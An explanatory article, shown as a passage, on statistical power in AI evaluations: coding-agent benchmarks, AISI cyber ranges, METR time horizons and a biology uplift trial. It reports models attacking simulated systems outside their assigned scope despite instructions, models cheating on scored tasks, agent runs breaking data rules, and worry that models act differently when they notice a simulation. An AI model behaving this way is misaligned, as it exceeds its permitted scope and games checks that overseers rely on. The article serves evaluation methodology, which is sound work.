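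The formula assumes that the tester knows σ. A tester who estimates it from the same runs needs 10 per agent instead of 9, but the correction is much larger when runs are very few. For a 5-point gain, the formula gives two runs per agent, yet a test that estimates σ from those four scores has only about 45 percent power. A single run per agent provides no estimate of σ, so the tester has to take one from an earlier experiment.

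Borrowing a standard deviation is also risky, because ten runs don't measure it very precisely. If ten runs give an estimate of 1.5 points, the 95 percent interval is about 1.0 to 2.7. Detecting a 2-point gain would take 5 runs at the low end of that interval and 30 at the high end. Averaging over several similar agents narrows the interval, provided their scores vary by similar amounts.

### Rerun noise and the choice of tasks

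Nine runs can show that an agent is 2 points better on these 500 tasks. Most readers of a benchmark score want to know how well the agent will do on other software issues. The choice of tasks adds a second source of uncertainty there, because another set of 500 equally typical issues might suit one agent better. As in Miller's example with 198 questions, more runs on the same tasks can't remove this uncertainty.

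For an agent that solves half of the tasks in a single run, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 2.2 points, which includes noise from both the choice of tasks and rerunning the agent. If reruns have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the choice of tasks contributes about 1.7 points (variances add, so 2.2² is roughly 1.5² + 1.7²). Averaging ten runs would lower the standard error only to just over 1.7 points, and more runs could not reduce the part that comes from the choice of tasks.

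Pairing the two agents' results task by task reduces the variance of the difference between their scores. If the scores vary equally and have a correlation of r, pairing multiplies that variance by 1 − r. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, puts the correlation between leading models' scores on popular tests at 0.3 to 0.7. Miller's example of a 3-point gap understates the benefit of pairing. It uses a one-third cut in variance, but his formula gives a cut of one half, which would reduce the number of questions needed from 969 to about 730.

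The table applies these formulas to two agents that each solve about half of the 500 tasks, with a rerun standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.3 between single-run scores. It gives the smallest true difference, in points, that a test would detect with 80 percent power.

| Runs per agent | On these 500 tasks only | On similar tasks, paired | On similar tasks, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
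| 1 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.4 | 6.6 |

With nine runs, the tester can detect a 2-point advantage on these tasks but can't reliably extend the claim to similar tasks unless the advantage is at least about 5 points. Going from 9 runs to 36 barely lowers that 5-point threshold. Adding new tasks helps much more. Nine runs on 500 tasks take 4,500 attempts per agent, and with one attempt at each of 4,500 different tasks, the tester could detect a difference of about 2.5 points. But someone would have to find those issues and write reliable tests for them, so rerunning old tasks is often the only practical option.

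The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic, because many of the 500 issues come from the same repositories. If an agent's results on those issues are correlated, the effective sample size is below 500.

### Small test sets

Miller recommends intervals based on the normal curve, which work well for tests with many questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers this approximation unrealistic for the tests of a few dozen tasks that many teams now write themselves. The approximation is worst for agents with success rates near 0 or 100 percent. If an agent's true success rate is 90 percent and the test has 30 tasks, the 95 percent normal-curve (Wald) interval contains the true rate only 81 percent of the time.

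Comparing two agents with the normal approximation can lead to a similar error. Suppose agents A and B try the same 50 tasks. A alone solves five, B alone solves none, and they have the same result on the other 45. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 2 percent, so A seems significantly better. The exact paired test gives 6 percent, which is not significant.

Researchers often use the bootstrap to avoid assuming a normal curve. They draw thousands of new task sets at random from the observed tasks, allowing repeats, and measure how much the result varies. In the example, they would also conclude that A is better. Tasks that only B can solve may well exist, but none are among the observed tasks, so none can appear in a redrawn set. Arawjo simulated small tests and warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

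Most researchers don't yet choose an interval at all. According to a survey that Arawjo cites, only 16 percent of more than 400 published benchmark papers reported any statistics.

### Fifty-two runs on one task

A company choosing a coding agent may care about one kind of job rather than an average over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) therefore repeated a single task many times in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. Each agent received working code that trained a model to predict flight delays, and had to improve the predictions. The researchers scored the resulting model by its AUC on a million flights that the agent had never seen. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one.

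In the first experiment, six agents had three runs each on six language models. On four of the models, the gap between the best and worst agents' averages was about as large as the gap between a single agent's best and worst runs. A second experiment paired three agents with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, for 312 runs in all. The median standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest pairing averages.

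The researchers used the 52 runs to calculate how often a three-run comparison would favor the weaker pairing. When both pairings used the same language model, this happened in 28 to 44 percent of all possible draws. Detecting the widest gap among the six pairings would take about 20 runs of each, and detecting the widest gap between two agents on the same language model, 0.0053, would take about 66. Both figures are probably too low for planning a new test, because the researchers chose the largest gaps after seeing the data. On one of the models, the widest gap between agents was smaller and would take 113 runs of each to detect.

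These counts don't apply directly to SWE-bench, where averaging over 500 tasks removes much of the noise. They are more relevant to a buyer with one important job, because that buyer can't average over many tasks.

Three runs are more useful for finding a good result than for ranking agents. Keeping the best of three raised the median AUC by 0.0081, nearly as much as the whole spread between pairings. However, the selection has to exclude runs that cheated. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A buyer who kept the highest score would likely pick one of them.

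The researchers also tested the finished programs on flights from the following year. On those flights, the programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the starting code.

### Cutting the number of tasks

If repeats are expensive, a tester might save money by leaving out some tasks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used published results to find out how many are necessary. For each pair of agents, he revealed the completed results in random order and checked when a partial set supported the same conclusion as the full benchmark. A partial set counted as sufficient if it met three requirements:

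- it gave the wrong answer at most 5 percent of the time in either direction
- it almost always covered every group of tasks, such as every repository, before reaching a conclusion
- it left at most 25 percent of comparisons undecided

Comparing agents on AppWorld, a test of using everyday apps, required only 15 percent of its 585 tasks. For tau-bench, which tests conversations with customers, 25 percent was enough. SWE-bench Verified required 90 percent. With a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, the rule rarely gave a wrong answer, but only because it left 94 percent of comparisons undecided. SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version, did not meet the requirements even with 95 percent of its tasks.

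Part of the difference comes from Huang's requirement that each repository appear roughly in proportion to its size. When he relaxed it by one task per repository, 75 percent of SWE-bench Lite was enough. The answer also depends on how large a lead matters to the user. Under the original rule, 35 percent of Lite was enough to tell whether one agent led by more than 10 points.

Huang treated the full benchmark's result for each pair of agents as correct, although it comes from recorded runs and a rerun could give a different result. On SWE-bench Verified, 18 of his 78 pairs of agents were within 5 points of each other. If two agents are truly 1 point apart on these tasks and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across reruns, comparing one run of each will put them in the wrong order about one time in three. For close pairs, running 90 percent of the tasks may therefore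 reproduce a result that a second full run would reverse.

### What repeats cost

The experiment on SWE-bench Verified used about 3,500 hours of GPU time for the two models the researchers ran themselves. That is about 44 hours per run, so comparing two such agents with 9 runs each would take nearly 800 hours. Detecting a 1-point gain would take over 3,000 hours. A large AI company can easily afford that much computing, but many university groups can't.

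Costs are higher for the strongest models. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort on writing their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar video games scored from 0 to 100. Each combination wrote three harnesses and revised each one twice, which produced 81 versions. The study evaluated each version once, and the whole program cost at least $18,129 at list prices. Evaluating each version ten times would have added about $145,000.

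One harness, evaluated ten times on the same 20 games, scored between 43.4 and 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The average gain from two revisions across all 27 harnesses was 2.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 7.4. The study could reliably detect only gains of about 6.5 points or more.

The $145,000 would probably have bought very little. If every harness varied as much as the one tested repeatedly, even unlimited evaluations would have lowered the smallest detectable gain only to about 5.9 points, because the 27 harnesses responded very differently to revision. Building 126 harnesses and evaluating each version once would cost about $85,000 and could detect a gain of 3 points. This comparison assumes that the repeatedly tested harness is typical. If the others were twice as noisy, unlimited evaluations could lower the smallest detectable gain to about 2 points,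 making repeats far more valuable.

### When the gap is large

One run per agent is enough for a large improvement, such as a new generation of models that beats the old one by 10 points on SWE-bench Verified. It gives more than 80 percent power to detect a gap of that size, even if the claim extends to similar tasks, provided that the tester has a good estimate of the noise. Lehmann and Vahdati also reproduced a large gain. One harness had gained 33 points between its first and last versions, and three fresh comparisons gave an average gain of 31.

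But a new model doesn't always change the score much. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their three agents another 52 times each on a larger model from the same family. The larger model was clearly better on average, but only by 0.0091, slightly less than the standard deviation between identical runs. Someone who ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28 percent of the time, and detecting the difference would take about 21 runs of each. The gain was more than twice as large with one agent as with either of the others.

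The scaffold can matter even more on SWE-bench Verified. Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 32 points when both models used the nano-agent scaffold at the temperatures their developers suggest. With R2E-Gym, it led by half a point, too little for ten runs of each model to distinguish from zero. One run per model would have been enough to establish the 32-point lead, but more runs with nano-agent could not have shown that the lead nearly vanished with R2E-Gym.

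## Cyber ranges and day-long tasks: AI capability claims from a handful of attempts

Researchers can run tens of thousands of attempts at SWE-bench tasks because each one is fairly short. A simulated attack on a company's network can take an AI model many hours and tens of millions of tokens, so testers often stop after about ten attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs such attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, uses long tasks to estimate how long a job can be, in human working time, before a model becomes more likely to fail than to succeed.

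### Ten attempts at one network

AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a corporate network. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

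| Model | Range | Attempts finished | Exact 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The difference between six completions and three is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). If the true rates are 30 and 60 percent, AISI would need about 42 attempts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or about 49 with the correction for Fisher's test. With ten attempts per model, the chance is only about one in eight. If one model's true rate is 30 percent, the other's would have to be about 95 percent for ten attempts each to give 80 percent power.

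Ten attempts are much better suited to showing whether a model can finish at all, because one genuine completion proves that it can. A model with a true success rate of 26 percent or more would finish at least once in ten attempts at least 95 percent of the time. For judging danger, whether the model can finish may matter more than its exact rate, since an attacker can often try again. Even at a true rate of 7 percent, the bottom of the interval for three completions, ten independent attempts would include at least one success about half the time.

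Failures are less informative. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, did not finish in any of its ten attempts, but a model that finishes 15 percent of the time would fail all ten one time in five. The p-value for the difference between Mythos Preview's three completions and Opus 4.6's none is 21 percent. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, but Opus 4.6 may also have been capable of it.

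The intervals apply only to further attempts on the same network. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, although it had taken over the whole corporate network in The Last Ones.

### Counting steps

Scoring a 20-hour task only as finished or unfinished discards most of what happened, so AISI also counts the steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Since three of Mythos Preview's attempts completed all 32, its other seven must have averaged about 18.

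These figures imply a standard deviation of at least 6.9 steps for Mythos Preview. If the standard deviation for Opus 4.6 was 4 steps, a t-test of the two averages gives a p-value of about 3 percent. If it was also 6.9, the p-value is about 7 percent. The evidence could be somewhat weaker, because 6.9 is the minimum for Mythos Preview, but the step counts are probably better evidence of a difference than the completions were.

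Counting steps instead of completions helps most when neither model ever finishes. Suppose two models average 10 and 16 steps, each with a standard deviation of 4. With about eight attempts per model, counting steps would detect the difference 80 percent of the time, while no number of attempts would reveal it in the completion counts.

However, the steps within an attempt depend on one another. A model that gets stuck at step 10 usually can't try the later ones, so its failures come in a block. Treating ten attempts as 320 independent steps would give a p-value below one in 100,000 for the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Judging by the spread between attempts, Mythos Preview's 320 steps provide no more information than about 46 independent ones.

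An average number of steps also measures something different from a completion rate. A model that always stops at step 24 has a higher average than one that finishes all 32 steps in half its attempts and stops at step 10 in the rest, but only the second model can take over the network. The average also depends on how the designers divided the attack into steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones, which can give the same progress more or less credit than counting steps would.

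AISI's chart of the step counts shades the area between each model's best and worst attempts. Readers could easily mistake this for a confidence interval, but it tends to widen as testers add attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between best and worst averages 2.3 standard deviations for five attempts and 3.5 for 15. Some older models had 15 attempts with budgets of up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million. Their shaded areas could therefore narrow above 10 million tokens, even though the evidence there is weaker because it comes from fewer attempts.

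### What AISI claimed

AISI's conclusions in April mostly matched the evidence. It wrote that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once the model had access, and three completions are enough to support that claim. AISI also wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended networks. It called the model a step up from earlier ones, based on separate security puzzles as well as the range.

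In May, AISI cited the newer checkpoint as an example of how "later iterations of the same model can also meaningfully change our estimates". The increase from three completions to six does not establish an improvement by itself. The Cooling Tower result adds evidence of one, because the earlier checkpoint had never finished that range. If the earlier checkpoint had also made ten attempts there, the combined p-value for the two ranges would be about 7 percent.

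Better evidence came from the research organization Epoch AI, which compared models on an index that combines a range of cyber benchmarks. It found that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 and that the newer version was much better at developing exploits for software flaws. It noted that this gap had been hard to see on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. The newer version probably is better, but the ten attempts on The Last Ones could not have shown that.

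The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI had found GPT-5.5 to be at a similar level to Mythos Preview. That may be a fair summary of all the tests, but the equal scores on the range add little support for it. Each model completed the range in three of ten attempts, so the 90 percent interval for the difference between their true completion rates extends about 30 percentage points either side of zero.

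AISI has since released optstop, a software tool that makes more runs where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. In cyber range tests, testers could use it to stop early on models that never get past the first few steps and save attempts for close comparisons. They have to plan such a procedure carefully, because checking for significance five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate from 5 to about 14 percent.

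### Attacks outside the permitted scope

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models given a security assignment would attack simulated software outside the assignment's scope. The safeguards that normally block such activity were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 in none.

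The article doesn't give the number of runs, but the percentages narrow it down. If each model had the same number, the smallest that fits both percentages after rounding is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Fisher's test then gives a p-value of 0.6 percent, so the difference would be clear. If the numbers were unequal, they could have been as small as 24 runs for Astra, with 7 attacks, and 16 for Sol, with 1 attack, and the p-value would be 11 percent.

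Forty-eight runs per model would also leave some uncertainty if many of them shared a scenario. For example, 48 runs split evenly across six scenarios, with a correlation of 0.2 between runs in the same scenario, have an effective sample size of 20. With 20 independent runs per model, similar percentages would mean about 6 attacks by one model and 1 by the other, and the p-value would be about 9 percent.

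AISI summarizes its results by saying that Astra attacks "more frequently than previous OpenAI models" in simulations. If each model had 48 independent runs, the data would support that claim well. They would not show that Sol attacks more often than GPT-5.5. Sol attacked 3 times and GPT-5.5 never did, which gives a p-value of 0.24, and GPT-5.5's true attack rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

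AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would on a real network. The choice of situations may also explain why OpenAI described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI's tests included a simulation built from more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra could behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse in the situations AISI created, so neither result has to be due to chance.

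### A range the new models always finished

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported results for its hardest range, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defenses and no planted attack route. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

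With 95 percent confidence, the two Astra models' true success rates on this range are at least 78 and 76 percent. The second bound falls to 66 percent if the interrupted run counts as a failure. Mathur does not say how many attempts Sol made, but two would have been enough to show a significant difference from either Astra model. About a dozen attempts per model are far too few to distinguish a 30 percent success rate from a 60 percent one, but more than enough when one model always succeeds and the other always fails.

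Neither Astra model failed, so their success rates cannot show which is better. Time and cost can still separate models that always finish, as step counts can for models that never do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

At those prices, 42 attempts would cost about $7,000 for the newer model and $18,000 for the older one. AISI could probably afford that for an important comparison. But the computing bill excludes the staff time needed to keep the simulated network working and examine what the models did.

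A network misconfiguration in all 23 completed runs gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, so the results cannot show how often the models would succeed from the intended starting point. The range also had no human defenders, so Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

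Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* says the tests revealed the Astra models to be "far more capable" than Mythos Preview. That may well be true, but the reported comparison on Zero Energy was with Sol, and Mythos Preview's published completions came from other ranges.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours. It means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

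1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For some tasks, METR uses expert estimates instead.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers examine suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the task.
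3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50 percent horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and a horizon of 2 hours, the model succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

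Six runs on one task give much less information than one run on each of six tasks. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the remaining third, the results of two runs on the same task would have a correlation of about 0.67, and six runs on one task would give only about as much information as 1.4 runs on different tasks.

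### Five tasks at the top of the scale

METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Despite the words "at least", 16 hours is not a statistical lower bound, because the interval extends well below it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

As The Decoder pointed out, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. To locate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. A model that solves all five could still have a true success rate anywhere from 55 percent to nearly 100 percent on tasks of that length. At 55 percent, its horizon is only slightly longer than the tasks, while near 100 percent it may be many times longer.

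A simplified example shows how much one task can matter. If five 20-hour tasks alone determined the horizon and b = 1, the formula would give 13 hours for a model that solves two tasks, 30 hours for three and 80 hours for four. For a model that solves all five, there would be no upper limit. METR's actual fit also uses the shorter tasks, which make the result steadier but cannot show where a model that solves nearly all of them would begin to fail.

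If the time horizon doubles every four months, the interval from 8.5 to 55 hours covers about 11 months of progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an even less precise METR estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The two intervals overlap almost completely, so METR's estimates do not show which model has the longer horizon.

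The choice of analysis also matters more when the data are thin. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent but affected earlier models less. METR (2026) explained that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models approached the limits of its tasks.

AISI had the same problem with its own time horizon for cyber tasks, which it defines at 80 percent success. Only six of the tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Six successes out of six give a lower bound of 61 percent on the success rate for similar tasks, so they cannot by themselves establish a rate of 80 percent. That would take 14 different tasks, all solved. AISI acknowledged that its longest estimates relied on only six tasks and that it could not yet tell whether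 the latest models marked a faster trend.

AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes results comparable over time, but those results understate what the models can do with more tokens.

### When cheating changes the score

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks, and its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

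| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

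More runs would not have resolved the disagreement. Suppose that, on 20-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly in 35 percent of runs, cheats in 40 percent and fails in 25 percent. If those tasks determine the horizon and b = 1, the horizon is 11 hours when cheating counts as failure, 28 hours when METR discards the cheating runs and 60 hours when cheating counts as success. With a million runs, METR would know the three percentages almost exactly, but the three horizon estimates would be the same. Each estimate's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty under one scoring rule, so it does not show how much another rule would change the result.

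Counting cheating as success may credit a model with skills it lacks, while counting it as failure may understate what the model could have achieved honestly. Testers have to repair the tasks so that the shortcut no longer works, then run them again.

Models other than Sol have also cheated. According to The Decoder, all five models in a separate AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, at rates from 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives an interval of about 11 to 18 percent if the runs were independent. That is fairly precise, but it does not determine how much credit a model should receive for the runs in which it cheated.

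### Longer tasks in November

METR released a larger update on 20 November 2026. As part of it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated models on work relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks address the main cause of the wide intervals.

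*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week would be well above the 16 hours given for Mythos Preview but still inside that model's earlier interval, so the two figures do not show how much longer Astra's horizon is.

The new set also included open-ended work, such as designing evaluations for METR. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Scores on such tasks depend on people's judgment as well as the model's performance, so testers need enough judges and enough runs.

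## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices: 153 people and nine successes

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. To measure it, researchers have to recruit people, because a model's score on a biology test doesn't show how much the model would help a beginner in a laboratory. Each person is a single test run, which may last weeks. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave half of them AI help. Nine people completed the main sequence of tasks, four with AI and five without.

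### How the trial worked

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited adults from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions and could make as many attempts as they liked. Their only training was in safety rules and a short course on using language models.

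An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, so any difference in ability between the groups would be due to chance. The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, but the laboratory's network blocked language models. The AI group could use the same resources and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who scored the work did not, because two couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed the groups together before scoring.

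Before the work began, the researchers also registered their main outcome, the share of each group that completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Registration stops researchers from trying several outcomes and announcing whichever one looks best.

The researchers made some later changes before they learned who was in which group, so the changes were unlikely to favor either one. For example, they lowered the pass mark for virus production fivefold to match what their own staff could achieve. As a result, 23 people met the final standard for that task, while only 20 met the intermediate standard, which was meant to be easier but used a different measurement.

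### Why 153 people gave so little information

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the sequence, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. They chose a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and therefore needs fewer people, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90 percent power. The calculation was correct, but the success rates they assumed were too high. They had expected 58.5 percent of the internet group to succeed at molecular cloning and 42 percent at virus production,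 and the actual figures were 18 and 12 percent.

Experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, though less so, predicting completion rates of 12 and 27 percent. At those rates, 90 percent power would have required about 118 people per group, and the trial's actual groups would have given about 76 percent power.

Low completion rates do so much damage because the precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of successes. If a of n₁ people succeed in one group and b of n₂ in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

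√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

With 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, the standard error of the log risk ratio is 0.65, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.22 to 2.83, close to the published one. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, the reciprocals of the success counts. If the trial had included ten times as many people but still only nine successes, the interval would have been slightly wider, from 0.21 to 2.93.

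The same dependence applies to planning a trial. The table gives the number of people needed to detect a doubling with 80 percent power, and the number of successes expected in a trial of that size. It uses the same two-sided 5 percent test as the earlier comparisons.

| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | People per group | Expected successes in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82 | 49 |
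| 10% | 20% | 199 | 60 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 | 63 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,141 | 68 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 | 70 |

The number of people grows almost thirtyfold from top to bottom, but the number of successes stays between about 50 and 70, while Active Site's trial had nine. At the observed success rate of 6.6 percent, the trial would have needed about 640 people in all to detect a doubling of that rate, or about 500 with the one-sided test it used.

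With nine successes, even the one-sided test could have reached significance only if at least eight were in the AI group. The chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent was about 29 percent. Hong and colleagues calculated after the trial that the chance was 36 percent for a doubling of the odds and 73 percent for a tripling. They acknowledge that the trial was underpowered.

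### Looking for information elsewhere in the data

The researchers had much more data than nine successes and used it in several ways. The simplest, planned from the start, was to examine each task separately. The counts below are calculated from their published rates and ratios.

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Risk ratio (95 percent interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 of 77 | 59 of 76 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 33% |
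| Cell culture | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 5.9% |
| Molecular cloning | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 75% |
| Virus production | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 19% |
| RNA quantification | 8 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 29% |

Of the four tasks that the researchers named as secondary outcomes, cell culture came closest to significance, with a p-value of 5.9 percent, and had by far the narrowest interval. The researchers did not correct for testing four outcomes. If AI made no difference to any of them and the results were independent, at least one p-value would be that low about one time in five.

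Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture result was significant, with a p-value of 2.5 percent. This comparison is less reliable than the one with all 153 participants, because people decided whether to keep coming after learning which group they were in. The groups lost similar numbers of people (13 and 12), which is reassuring, but they may have lost different kinds of people.

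Completion times add information that a pass-or-fail count leaves out, such as whether someone succeeded in week three or week eight. The AI group completed cell culture about six days sooner on average, with an interval from one to 11 days. The researchers found no significant difference in time for the other tasks or for the whole sequence. The six-day difference supports the cell culture result but isn't independent evidence for it, because both come from the same 95 successes.

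The researchers then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22, but the steps are not independent, as in AISI's simulated network attacks. To avoid counting the same progress several times, the researchers also fitted a model to each person's furthest step. It gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI help moved people further along. This is decent evidence that AI help had some benefit, but not that it led people to complete more tasks.

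### The pooled estimate and its price

Hong and colleagues also analyzed all five tasks together, which gave them 279 successes instead of nine. They fitted a Bayesian model in which each participant has a level of skill and each task has its own difficulty and its own effect of AI. The model assumes that the five effects are related, so it moves each estimate toward their average, especially for tasks with little data. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was 85.5 percent.

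For the main sequence, the statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The effect changed direction because the model also used results from tasks where the AI group did better. Combining results this way is sensible if AI helps with all five tasks to a similar degree, but the participants' records suggest that it may not. People got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. In molecular cloning, the AI models often gave wrong answers, and AI users asked for materials sooner but were no quicker to ask for the right ones.

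A ratio for a "typical" task is also hard to interpret, because the largest possible ratio depends on how many people succeed without AI. In micropipetting, 78 percent of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio would have been only 1.29 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded.

The main weakness is that the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the planned one proved inconclusive. A reader can't know which other analyses they would have tried with different data, so the interval is less trustworthy than an identical one from a registered analysis. To address this, Hong and colleagues labelled the analysis as post hoc, published the code and compared four versions of the model, which broadly agreed on the pooled effect but differed on individual tasks. A ratio of about 1.4 is a good hypothesis for the next trial, but not an established fact.

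### A large effect is unlikely

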